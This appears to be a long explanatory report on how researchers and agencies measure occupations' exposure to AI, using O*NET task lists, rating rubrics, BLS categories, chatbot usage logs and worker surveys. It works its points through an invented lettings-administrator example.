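Survey researchers had the highest beta of any occupation in the human ratings, at 84%. Their alpha was 75%, so their zeta must have been about 94%. The raters therefore thought that AI could halve the time for nearly every task on the list, presumably including most of the work of getting reluctant people to answer questions. That work may be harder to speed up than the raters thought, since RTI's response rates have been falling for years.

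The researchers listed many of these problems themselves. They added that their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a list of separate tasks is not a valid description of how people do most of the work in an occupation.

### How far the measures agree

Eloundou and colleagues compared their scores with earlier ones, including those of Felten, Webb, and Frey and Osborne. Together with wages, the earlier measures explained between about 60% and 72% of the variation in the new scores. Felten's measure added little once the others were included, and Frey and Osborne's probabilities had a slightly negative relationship with the human ratings. Felten's ranking of occupations may still be related to the new one, because the other measures may already capture much of the same information.

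The measures agree best about broad groups. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared scores from several studies and found that they converge on higher-paid jobs as the most exposed. Agreement about particular occupations looks much weaker. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Morgan Frank and colleagues which found that measures from the past decade correlate only weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively. This must be partly because "AI" in these studies ranges from image recognition to chatbots.

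A result from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) probably explains how both findings can be true. The study used three recent language models to score how exposed O*NET tasks are to reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by rewarding success. Its scores correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with the beta scores from 2023, but the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.43 when the researchers left out tasks that the models rated physically infeasible for AI. The two measures agree on obvious contrasts, such as roofers being less exposed than accountants. They agree much less about which office jobs are more exposed than others, which is what a careers adviser or a finance ministry would most like to know.

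Some of the disagreement comes from which model does the rating. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues (2026) gave the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* to three newer models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure. Their ratings differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental and physical work. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* the three models' averages were much closer, between 29% and 33%, so the choice of model may matter more for some rubrics than for others.

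The level of detail in the task data also affects the scores. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) calculated one set of scores from O*NET's 41 generalized work activities, using data on how people use ChatGPT. Every occupation scored between 27% and 40%. The same researchers also built scores from individual tasks, using data from Anthropic's Claude, and these varied more widely. The use of data from two different products may explain some of the difference, but scores built from such broad categories are bound to be similar.

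Despite these problems, the older scores remain in use. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a November study of working conditions, used GPT-4's ratings from 2023 and Felten's index from 2021. It converted both to a common scale but noted that this does not mean they cover the same technology.

### Scores based on dated evidence

When GPT-4 rated a task in 2023, it had only the rubric, the task description and its training to draw on. In May 2026, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi argued in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* that such ratings are too weak a basis for public policy. They proposed giving the model recent news and research to read before it rates each task. Anyone can then see what a rating was based on and repeat it when the evidence changes.

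The first argument for using evidence was that it makes the ratings more stable. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's answers are. Raising it from 0 to 1 changed the ratings of more than 20% of tasks without evidence, but fewer than 1.6% with evidence. This stability makes the ratings easier to reproduce, but not necessarily more accurate.

Five people also judged 200 tasks on which the two methods had disagreed. A majority preferred the rating made with evidence for 70% of the tasks and the rating made without it for 24%. All five judges had helped write the study or belonged to the research group behind it. They didn't know which method had produced each rating, but none was chosen for expertise in the occupations, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

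In November the same three researchers published a fuller version, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026). Its ratings cover 18,796 tasks and take several steps:

1. A search program looks for passages relevant to the task among about 32,000 news articles and 21,000 research abstracts, and keeps up to five.
2. Seven openly available language models each receive these passages, the task, and six O*NET ratings of working conditions, such as how much face-to-face discussion the occupation involves.
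3. Each model splits the task into smaller steps and rates it according to the step that takes up most of the time.
4. The researchers average the seven ratings, and then average the tasks within each occupation, using estimates of working time as weights.

They also updated the rubric so that "direct exposure" now means an AI agent could halve the time a task takes by using a web browser and ordinary office software. ChatGPT could not use these tools in early 2023.

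The new ratings differ from GPT-4's mainly in the share of tasks classified as software-dependent, which was 41% for GPT-4 and between 12% and 24% for the new models. Six of the seven new models also rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 did. The comparison between the two indices therefore depends on how much weight software-dependent tasks receive. The table shows how many American workers are in occupations with a score above 50%, based on 2021 employment figures.

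| Credit for software-dependent tasks | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (alpha) | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| One quarter | 10.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Half (beta) | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| Three quarters | 61.5 million | 46.0 million |
| Full (zeta) | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

The count from the 2023 ratings rises more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom, though the ratings are the same throughout. Mouchel and colleagues say the right amount of credit depends on what the index is for, so it can't be settled with data. An agency planning next year's training courses might reasonably use alpha, and one planning a decade ahead might prefer zeta, but either agency should publish both figures.

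They also tested the effect of the evidence by running the same models without the passages, the working conditions and the step-by-step instructions. The average task score was 0.47 without this material and 0.31 with it, so the material made the models' ratings considerably more conservative. But it did not make the models better at ranking tasks. One test measured whether physical tasks scored lower than other tasks, on a scale where guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. The models scored 0.92 without the extra material and 0.89 with it, while GPT-4's ratings from 2023 scored 0.82.

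This weakens the case the same team made in May. Newer models and a newer rubric seem to account for most of the improvement in ranking, while the evidence mainly lowers the totals. It is also unclear which part of the evidence lowers them, because the researchers added or removed all of it together.

A second version of the index adjusts the scores to fit records of what people use Claude for. Court reporters score 0.21 on this version, down from 0.96 in the 2023 scores. General paediatricians fall from 0.48 to 0.05, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86. The results for paediatricians and paralegals seem plausible, but nobody has checked the new ratings with people who do these jobs. News about AI also covers offices far better than building sites or care homes, so a low score for physical work may only reflect a lack of news coverage.

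Despite these weaknesses, the approach has a practical advantage over the 2023 scores. The researchers designed it to run again as new articles appear and to save a dated version each time, so users can compare versions task by task. The final rating is still a language model's judgement, but readers can look up what the model read.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

Official statisticians have started to publish exposure measures too. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorted the 831 occupations in its employment projections into groups with low, moderate, high and very high exposure. It put 206 of them, about a quarter, in the very high group.

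BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combines five sources. Three are theoretical: scores by Felten and colleagues, by Eloundou and colleagues, and by Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang, who had an older OpenAI model apply the time-saving rubric. The other two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

For each source, BLS converted the scores to percentile ranks. An occupation with a rank of 0.8 scores higher than 80% of the others. BLS then calculated two medians for each occupation, one across the three theoretical sources and one across the two based on use. It used a clustering program to group occupations with similar pairs of medians. Some sources did not cover every occupation, so BLS estimated 211 of the 4,155 ranks, across 75 occupations.

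The five sources are not fully independent. Eloundou and colleagues and Eisfeldt and colleagues use the same rubric, so their ranks will usually determine the median of the three theoretical sources. For example, if they give an occupation ranks of 0.90 and 0.86, and Felten and colleagues give it 0.50, the median is 0.86. It would still be 0.86 if Felten's rank were 0.10. The Anthropic measure also depends on the rubric, because it counts a task only if the 2023 ratings show that AI could speed it up. A mistake in the rubric could therefore affect three of the five sources.

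Because the categories are based on ranks, they would stay the same if AI became equally better at the work of every occupation. "Very high" means high compared with other occupations, and BLS warns that it does not imply any absolute level of exposure.

BLS acknowledges other limits. The categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers, or separate automation from augmentation. The theoretical sources are based on AI no more capable than what was available in mid-2023, and most of the five leave out image and video generation. The sources based on use may reflect early adopters, and do not directly measure whether people in a given occupation used AI at work. An occupation in the "low" category is not necessarily safe from change.

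These warnings matter because BLS publishes the categories partly to help people choose careers, and a student who sees "very high" next to an occupation may well not read the methodology. BLS uses exposure research more cautiously. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, exposure estimates help its staff decide which occupations to study first. The staff generally adjust a projection only when they have convincing evidence for a change, and they do so conservatively. They expect most of the changes from AI to be in computing, the arts and media, business administration and legal services.

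### What O*NET's own review recommends

O*NET does not yet publish an exposure score. The June 2026 review by Putka and colleagues recommends that the programme consider 16 such scores. One of its three authors works for the National Center for O*NET Development, and the other two work for HumRRO, a research organisation.

| What the ratings would cover | Number of indices | Separate ratings for automation and augmentation |
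|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | 4 | No |
| Tasks, one at a time and as a set | 4 | Yes |
| Helpful behaviour outside the formal tasks | 4 | Yes |
| The whole job, as described by O*NET or in job advertisements | 4 | Yes |

Separate ratings for automation and augmentation would clearly improve on the time-saving rubric, which treats them alike. Putka and colleagues distinguish the two by whether a person remains responsible for the decisions. In the lettings example, a chatbot that drafts replies for the administrator to check would count as augmentation, and one that sends them itself as automation.

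Rating the tasks as a set is also sensible, because an average of their individual ratings can miss how tasks depend on one another. AI may be able to write a property description in seconds, but only after somebody has visited the property and taken notes. If the administrator still has to make that visit, AI could save less time than the individual ratings suggest.

The proposal on helpful behaviour covers actions such as volunteering to train a new colleague. Exposure research has largely ignored these, and the reviewers expect AI to affect them less than it affects formal tasks, so existing scores may overstate how much of a job AI could do. O*NET doesn't list such behaviours for each occupation, so the reviewers suggest having language models write the lists and then rate them. The results might reflect how a model describes a good colleague, so researchers would need to check them with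 actual colleagues.

Language models would produce all 16 sets of ratings, for practical reasons. The reviewers argue that few people know both an occupation and the current state of AI well enough to judge one against the other, and that finding enough of them for more than 800 occupations would be slow and expensive. The reviewers would use several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. They also point out that averaging human experts' answers can't correct a gap in knowledge that all the experts share. Averaging language models' answers has the same limitation, since the models learn from much of the same text.

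The reviewers were wary of relying on usage records from AI companies. Chat logs cover only some of the ways people use AI at work, and companies may stop publishing them. These are good reasons for a public database not to depend on them. But all 16 indices would be judgements about what AI could do or how closely a skill is connected with it, and none would record whether a person, an AI system or both had done a task.

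## Missing tasks, working time and differences between workers

An exposure score can be wrong even if every rating of what AI can do is right, because the task list may describe the work poorly. For example, the invented lettings administrator had a middle score (beta, which gives half credit to tasks that need added software) of 50% when its five tasks were weighted equally. The ratings stay the same in most of what follows, but the score still ranges from 20% to 69%.

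### Tasks that the list leaves out

To find out what O*NET misses, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (*TaskNet*, 2026) used an interview system to collect 2,726 descriptions of everyday tasks from 132 workers in six occupations, about 21 per worker. Software put these into standard wording and merged them into 202 task statements, which O*NET analysts accepted. Another 318 workers in the same occupations then rated the statements for relevance and importance, giving 7,923 ratings, or about 39 per statement.

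The table compares the result with O*NET's lists for the six occupations, using figures from EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026).

| | O*NET 31.0 | TaskNet |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks listed | 118 | 202 |
| Coverage of tasks that other workers reported | 79% | 89% |
| Coverage of activities in job advertisements | 70.2% | 72.5% |

Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined an existing description. TaskNet matched only 75% of O*NET's tasks, so about 30 never came up clearly enough in the interviews. Some of these may be tasks people no longer do, and others may be too rare to come up in only 22 interviews per occupation.

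The ten-point gain in coverage looks real, because the researchers measured it on workers' accounts they had not used to build the list. But a list with 71% more entries should cover more, and the gain is only about two points on job advertisements. The 79 new tasks make up 39% of TaskNet's statements but add only ten points of coverage, so workers probably mention them less often than the tasks O*NET already had.

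Phil Lewis, one of the six authors, works for the National Center for O*NET Development, so the analysts' approval is not independent. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that this approval also doesn't mean all 202 statements are now in the public database. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, probably found at least some of the workers. It has published research on TaskNet's results, and two of its recruitment notices, *Software Developer* and *Lawyer*, offered $64 and $73 an hour for an "O*NET Occupation Study" of up to 30 minutes. Both asked for at least four years' experience. If these were the TaskNet interviews, they missed junior staff, whose tasks may well be different.

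Mercor said AI had created or reshaped five tasks, according to EconoTimes, including designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated material in law. Acemoglu and Restrepo could only infer new tasks of this kind from industry data. By Mercor's count, though, at least 74 of the 79 missing tasks were missing for some other reason. Most seem to be ordinary work that O*NET had never listed.

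When Wang and colleagues recalculated exposure with the longer lists, some estimates rose and others fell. The arithmetic explains why. If a missing task deserves a weight of m and has a score of s, then:

corrected score = (1 − m) × old score + m × s

Adding a missing task raises the score if that task is more exposed than the average of those already listed, and lowers it if the task is less exposed. Suppose the lettings administrator's list omits a sixth task. With equal weights, adding it lowers the score from 50% to 42% if AI can't help with that task, and raises it to 58% if a chatbot can.

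### Frequency and working time

Equal weights are hard to defend when one task takes an hour a week and another takes two days. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, turn O*NET's frequency answers into task shares in four steps:

1. Count respondents who say the task is not part of their job as doing it zero times a year.
2. Convert the seven frequency categories into 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080 times a year. "Daily" becomes 260, one for each working day, and "hourly or more" becomes 2,080, one for each working hour.
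3. Average these numbers over all respondents to get the task's expected count.
4. Divide each task's count by the total for the occupation, so that the shares add up to 1.

If 80% of respondents do a task, half of them daily and half more than weekly, the expected count is 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 104), or about 146 times a year. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, used the same conversion.

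The result is a share of occasions. To get a share of time, each count would have to be multiplied by the task's duration:

time share of task k = (μ_k × d_k) / Σ_j (μ_j × d_j)

Here μ is the yearly count and d is the average duration. O*NET has no data on duration, so Bouquet and Sheffi give d the same value for every task in an occupation, and it cancels out.

This can give badly wrong results. In the next table, every lettings administrator works 2,080 hours a year and gives the same answers, and the time shares are the true ones.

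| Task | Frequency answer | Share of occasions | Time each occasion takes | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write property descriptions | Daily | 7% | 48 minutes | 10% |
| Answer routine email enquiries | Hourly or more | 60% | 6 minutes | 10% |
| Match rent payments to tenants' accounts | More than weekly | 3% | 4 hours | 20% |
| Show people round properties | Several times daily | 22% | 48 minutes | 30% |
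| Check properties for damage | Daily | 7% | 2 hours 24 minutes | 30% |

With the true time shares, beta is 10 + 10 + half of 20, or 30%. With the shares of occasions it is 69%, because six-minute emails dominate the count. Equal weights gave 50%, which is closer to 30%. The example is built to show the problem. In an occupation whose tasks take similar amounts of time, the frequency method would do much better than equal weights.

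Bouquet and Sheffi tested the assumption by supposing that nonroutine tasks take longer than routine ones. When nonroutine tasks took twice as long, their original shares still explained 86% of the variation in their adjusted shares. When they took five times as long, the figure was 56%. Bouquet and Sheffi argue that frequency should affect the shares much more than duration does, because the frequency weights range from 1 to 2,080 while durations are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one. I would not rely on that limit, because matching the rent takes 40 times as long as answering an email in the table, and both durations are plausible for an office. The test also gave every nonroutine task in an occupation the same multiplier, which leaves out most of the ways durations could differ.

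Even so, the frequency data cast doubt on equal weights. The median occupation in the study has 19 tasks, so three tasks would account for about 16% of the work if all were weighted equally. On average, the top three account for 31% and the top five for 46%. Errors in a few heavily weighted tasks can therefore matter more than errors in all the rest.

Time shares also affect how much a missing task matters. Suppose the administrator's list leaves out visiting tenants to settle disputes, which takes a fifth of the week and which AI can't speed up. Adding it leaves 80% of the time for the other five tasks and lowers beta from 30% to 24%. If the missing task were instead one that a chatbot could do in half the time, such as writing to contractors, adding it would raise beta to 44%.

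### What an hour of each task is worth

An employer deciding whether to buy software cares about both how many hours it saves and what those hours cost. Bouquet and Sheffi applied GPT-4's 2023 ratings to American employment and estimated that tasks exposed with added software take up 42% of working time but 51% of wages, while tasks with no exposure take up 43% of working time and 34% of wages. The differences come entirely from pay gaps between occupations, because the calculation gives every hour within an occupation the same value, whether a surgeon spends it on paperwork or surgery.

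In *Unbundling jobs*, Richardson and Wang (2026) try to value the tasks separately. Their project, run by the payroll company ADP and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, links job advertisements to the pay of the people in the jobs. The first results cover about 7,000 workers in selected IT jobs at more than 600 employers between 2019 and 2025. The researchers identified 25 of O*NET's intermediate work activities in the advertisements, then estimated how much more or less people earned when their job included each one, after adjusting for age, gender, year and employer.

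Pay was higher in jobs that involved designing databases, advising others on technology or developing technical specifications, and lower in jobs that involved maintaining equipment, monitoring systems or diagnosing faults. Richardson and Wang found that five activities lost value between 2019–22 and 2023–25. These included diagnosing faults, but also developing models of systems and explaining technical details, which were both associated with higher pay over the whole period.

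Workers in the sample were not paid separate rates for tasks such as designing and fixing databases, so these are not task prices in the ordinary sense. People who advise on technology may also earn more because they are senior. Advertisements describe what an employer wanted when hiring, which may not be what the worker ended up doing. The timing of the falls since 2022 fits AI as a cause, but weaker demand for particular IT specialisms could produce the same pattern.

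If reliable values existed, adding them to an exposure score would be simple. Suppose the agency could hire someone for £12 an hour to do only the administrator's three desk tasks, but would have to pay £18 an hour for viewings and damage checks. Weighting the tasks by cost instead of time would lower beta from 30% to 23%. An analyst should use the time-weighted figure for questions about the working week and the cost-weighted figure for questions about the wage bill.

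### Different workers under one code

All these scores describe an average worker. *A look at the new job task information*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics article, notes that O*NET supplies information only by occupation. It also describes a study in which David Autor and Michael Handel instead used a survey that asked individual workers about their tasks, and found meaningful differences between people in the same occupation. Their main calculations typically included 1,333 people, too few to describe many occupations separately.

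Nestoriak and Oh (2026), in *Work from Home*, later also found meaningful variation between jobs in the same occupation. They used a language model to sort task descriptions into O*NET's work activities. The descriptions came from the Bureau's Occupational Requirements Survey, which collects them for particular jobs. Workers in the same occupation also differ in whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports from a national survey that, within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

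An average can hide differences between workers. Suppose four in ten lettings administrators work only at a desk and spend a quarter of their time on descriptions, a quarter on emails and half on rent payments. The other six divide their time equally between viewings and damage checks.

| | Share of administrators | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Desk staff | 40% | 75% |
| Staff who visit properties | 60% | 0% |
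| Average | 100% | 30% |

The average time shares are still 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30%, and the average score is still 30%, but no administrator has a score near 30%. A study that counts workers in occupations with a score above half would count none of the administrators, even though 40% of them should be counted.

In their reply to Frey and Osborne, Arntz and colleagues found far fewer workers at high risk when they measured workers individually. Here, measuring individuals makes the number larger. The direction depends partly on the occupation's average. If the average is above the cut-off, individual data will reveal some workers below it, and vice versa. O*NET's published ratings aren't enough to determine the direction, because they show what percentage of respondents do each task but not which tasks the same person does.

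### Broad, narrow and vague tasks

Dividing the tasks differently can also change an occupation's score, even if the work stays the same. Suppose O*NET's staff replaced "answer routine email enquiries" with three statements, about enquiries on rents, viewings and pets. With equal weights, the administrator's beta would rise from 50% to 64%. Weighting tasks by time removes this problem, since the three new tasks would split the original task's 10% share.

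They don't help when a task statement is too broad for a single rating. For example, checking a property for damage includes writing a report afterwards. If the report takes a third of the time and a chatbot could halve that, rating the report separately from the inspection would raise the time-weighted beta from 30% to 40%. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (Ho, 2026) raises the same problem with AI research, where O*NET's tasks are too coarse to track automation even in the occupations closest to it.

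The level of detail has also changed over time. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) extracted 114,873 task entries for 12,374 occupation codes from the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, and 20,024 entries for 974 codes from a 2018 release of O*NET. The average number of tasks per code rose from about nine to about 21, while each code came to cover far more kinds of job. One old entry may correspond to several new ones, or several old entries to one new one. A researcher who counts tasks that have appeared or disappeared has to separate real changes in the work from changes in how the compilers divided it up.

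Even a task of the right size can be worded too vaguely to show how much AI could help with it. One of O*NET's statements for human factors engineers, who study how people use equipment, begins "Conduct interviews or surveys of users". That could mean emailing a questionnaire or spending a morning beside a machine operator, and AI would help much more with the questionnaire. Mouchel and colleagues warn that a task that sounds suitable for AI may in practice depend on physical access, real-time interaction, exact execution or responsibility for serious consequences. They give their models O*NET's ratings of working conditions, but this only partly solves the problem because the ratings describe whole occupations rather than individual tasks.

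In the lettings example, "match rent payments to tenants' accounts" might mean comparing two lists, which a general chatbot could do. It might also include taking responsibility for clients' money, and a rater could then reasonably choose "no exposure". The time-weighted beta is 40% on the first reading and 20% on the second. Two raters who both understood AI well could therefore arrive at different figures because they disagreed about what the job involves.

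### Tasks that depend on one another

An average can hide how tasks depend on each other. This dependence often arises because each task supplies information for the next, which is why one person does several of them. For example, an administrator who shows a couple round a flat learns that they have a dog and that the landlord has agreed to repaint. The administrator uses that knowledge when writing emails about the tenancy, and perhaps when checking for damage two years later.

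Suppose a chatbot cuts the time for each email from six minutes to three, which is just enough for the task to count as exposed under the rubric from Eloundou and colleagues. If the administrator must first spend two minutes telling the chatbot what happened at the viewing, each email takes five minutes, even though the chatbot writes just as well. The saving is then 17%, so the task no longer counts as exposed and the time-weighted beta falls from 30% to 20%.

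Shared context also makes it harder to turn saved time into fewer jobs. If AI saves each of ten administrators a fifth of their week, the agency has two people's worth of spare hours. To cut two jobs, it would need the other eight administrators to take over those two people's landlords, tenants and half-finished arrangements. In an office with one administrator, there may be nobody to take over the rest of the job.

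Dependence between tasks can also work in AI's favour. Software that matches the rent payments already has a record of who is late, so it can write the reminder without being given that information. Separate ratings of the two tasks would each include the work of passing information between a person and a machine, which disappears when the software does both.

AI may also reduce handovers between people. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found that 43.5% of work-related, occupation-specific ChatGPT messages concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation. These messages are requests for help, which are weaker evidence than records of who finished the tasks. If a lettings administrator starts using AI to draft tenancy agreements that once went to a solicitor, the solicitor loses a task and the administrator, who met the tenants, handles the whole case. Neither occupation's existing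 task list would show the change.

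## Checking exposure scores against AI use and employment

Exposure scores are predictions, which researchers can now compare with two kinds of data on AI use. AI companies publish figures on the tasks people bring to their chatbots, and survey researchers ask workers which tasks they use AI for. Economists have also tested the scores against employment, to see whether hiring has changed most in the highest-scoring occupations.

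### How a conversation becomes a task

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all matched chat logs to O*NET. Anthropic's version, the Anthropic Economic Index, works in four steps:

1. Draw a sample of conversations with Claude.
2. Use a language model to match each conversation to an O*NET task.
3. Label the conversation as automation if the person delegated the work to Claude, or as augmentation if they worked on it together. Some conversations are neither.
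4. Add up the conversations for each task, and use O*NET's lists to convert the totals into figures for occupations.

If a lettings administrator asks Claude for an advert for a two-bedroom flat and leaves with the finished text, the conversation would probably count as automation. It would count as augmentation if the administrator wrote a draft and improved it with Claude over several rounds. In both cases the log ends with the conversation, so it doesn't show whether the administrator posted the advert unchanged, rewrote it or threw it away.

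Bick and colleagues describe how the companies count AI use differently. Anthropic and Microsoft count a whole conversation as one use. OpenAI's ChatGPT study counts each user message separately and classifies it using the ten messages before it as context. An exchange with ten user messages therefore counts ten times in OpenAI's data and once in Anthropic's. OpenAI and Microsoft also match uses to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities instead of its tasks.

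Microsoft's study of its Copilot assistant classifies each conversation twice, by what the user wanted and by what the AI did. If someone asks how to clear a jammed printer, the user's goal is to repair equipment, but the AI's action is to give advice. Separating the two helps show who did the work, because the user still has to clear the jam.

Anthropic updates its data most often. Its *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) covers one million conversations sampled from 5 to 12 February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The conversations came from the Claude app and the API, which lets businesses connect their own software to Claude. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic in the app, down from 24% three months earlier. Coding was still the largest use, at 35%.

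The latest edition, Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), samples often enough to show how use changes from hour to hour. It adds a label for what each conversation produced and reports API use separately from use of Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic also estimates how often Claude succeeds at each task by having Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each sampled conversation. This estimate comes closer to measuring completed work than a count of requests does, but it relies on Claude's judgment of its own success, which an employer might not share.

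### Anthropic's penetration measure

In March 2026 two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, combined these logs with the 2023 exposure ratings to estimate how much of each occupation's work people already use Claude for. They call the result for a task its "penetration". Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

r_i = [usage_i ≥ 100] × [β_i ≥ 0.5] × A_i

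Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The first requires at least 100 observations of the task in Claude's work-related traffic. The second requires a beta of at least 0.5 in the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so tasks rated as not exposed always score zero. A_i is an automation factor between 0.5 and 1, which is higher when more of the use is automation. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' penetration, weighted by Claude's estimates of working time.

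The table applies the formula to the invented lettings administrator, with made-up usage figures.

| Task | Share of time | Beta | Claude conversations | Automation factor | Penetration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write property descriptions | 10% | 1 | 5,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer routine email enquiries | 10% | 1 | 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Match rent payments to tenants' accounts | 20% | 0.5 | 60 | 0.9 | 0 |
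| Show people round properties | 30% | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Check properties for damage | 30% | 0 | 400 | 0.5 | 0 |

The occupation scores 14%, compared with a time-weighted beta of 30%. Damage checks score zero because the 2023 raters thought AI could not help with them, even though administrators held 400 conversations about them, perhaps to write up their findings. Rent matching scores zero because it falls short of the threshold. Another 40 conversations about it would raise the occupation's score from 14% to 32%.

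The threshold also means that 100 conversations count for as much as 100,000. Penetration is therefore best described as the share of an occupation's time that goes on tasks for which a noticeable number of people somewhere have used Claude, with a discount for augmentation. It is not the share of workers who use Claude, or the share of their time they spend with it.

Anthropic (2026) found that 68% of Claude use was on tasks with a beta of 1, and only 3% on tasks with a beta of 0. This supports the ratings, since people mostly use Claude where the raters thought it would help. But the figures describe conversations, and coding alone produces a large share of those, so they don't show that people use Claude for most of the high-scoring tasks. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had any penetration, whereas Anthropic reports average beta scores as high as 94% in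 computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office work.

A zero is hard to interpret. Perhaps nobody uses AI for the task, or too few people do to reach the threshold. People may also use other AI products, which wouldn't appear in Claude's logs. For example, lawyers may use a specialist legal product, and office workers may use the assistant that came with their email.

### What the logs can't show

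Logs also leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, so they can't give an adoption rate. Bick and colleagues show why with a short equation. The number of chats about a task is:

chats = ω × a × n

Here ω is how common the task is among workers, a is the share of those workers who use AI for it, and n is the number of chats each use takes. Suppose each use takes one chat. If 400 in every 1,000 workers write reports and 10% of them use AI to do it, they produce 40 chats. If 50 in every 1,000 analyse survey data and 60% of them use AI to do it, they produce 30. Report writing appears more often in the logs, although workers who analyse data are six times as likely to use AI for that task. If each analysis took five chats instead, data analysis would appear more often, even though the same workers were using AI.

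The main ChatGPT and Claude studies also excluded employers' accounts, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released some data on business customers. The logs usually don't show the user's occupation, which the O*NET categories depend on. Bick and colleagues give the example of an economics professor who asks a chatbot to analyse data for a research project. In O*NET, this analysis is part of the professor's task "research topics in area of expertise". A classifier given only the chat will probably label it "analyze data to identify trends", which O*NET lists under other occupations.

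As a result, a few generic activities account for a large share of the chats. The table shows the most common activity in each company's data and in the survey by Bick and colleagues.

| Intermediate work activity | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit written materials or documents | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Design computer systems or applications | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 2.0% |
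| Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 0.5% |
| Direct organisational operations or procedures | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% |

Only 2.4% of American workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task. Far more people edit, but O*NET includes their editing in tasks such as preparing reports or drafting contracts. If researchers use O*NET to match AI chats about editing to occupations, they will credit editors with requests that came from solicitors and sales managers. This affects any study that uses such figures to rank occupations by AI use.

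Across all 332 activities, no two of the four sources have a correlation above 0.4. This probably overstates the disagreement, because a few very large categories dominate the calculation. When the researchers compared the activities' ranks instead of their sizes, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.69. Combining the activities into nine broad groups raised the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to 0.94, but Microsoft's data still matched the others poorly.

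The survey isn't a reliable standard for judging the logs, either. It recorded almost no editing because it listed editing as an option for very few respondents. Earlier rounds asked about basic activities and found that writing was the most common use of AI at work, as OpenAI's data also suggest.

The largest gap is still the lack of data on which output people use. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2026, AI agents at the company worked interactively for six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so a log of what the agents produced would be a poor guide to what anyone used.

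### Asking workers about their tasks

Bick and colleagues avoided several of these problems by starting from the worker's occupation. They used four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, from August and November 2025 and February and May 2026. Each round had about 5,000 respondents, including people without jobs.

Respondents typed in their job title and chose the closest match from a list. The survey then showed them the ten most important detailed work activities for that occupation, according to O*NET. They ticked the ones they do in their job, 4.7 on average, and anyone who used generative AI at work then ticked the ones it regularly helps with. An activity's adoption rate is the share of the people doing it who use AI for it.

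By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The next table shows some of the highest and lowest adoption rates, with all four rounds combined.

| Occupation | Use AI at work | Activity | Use AI for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87% | Read documents to gather technical information | 61% |
| Chief executives | 80% | Prepare research reports | 61% |
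| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 11% | Inspect electrical systems for defects | 0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 8% | Collect biological specimens from patients | 0% |

Bick and colleagues call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI, and in about 40% of occupations, at least half do. Adoption rates for activities, meaning the share of people doing an activity who use AI for it, are lower. More than 40% of activities have a rate of at least 20%, but fewer than 3% reach 50%, and none exceeds 70%. Occupations have higher rates because someone who uses AI for any part of the job counts as a user.

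The survey's respondents belong to a commercial panel that pays them a few dollars at most. The researchers weight the answers to match official statistics, but people who answer online surveys for money may still be unusually comfortable with new software. However, the survey's estimates of ChatGPT use closely match those from a survey that recruited people by post at random addresses. Some respondents will have overlooked AI built into their ordinary software, so the researchers treat their figures as a lower bound.

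Some rates are based on as few as 20 people. If the true rate for an activity were 14%, a random sample of 20 would contain no users about one time in 20. The zeros in the table therefore indicate low rates, not necessarily rates of zero.

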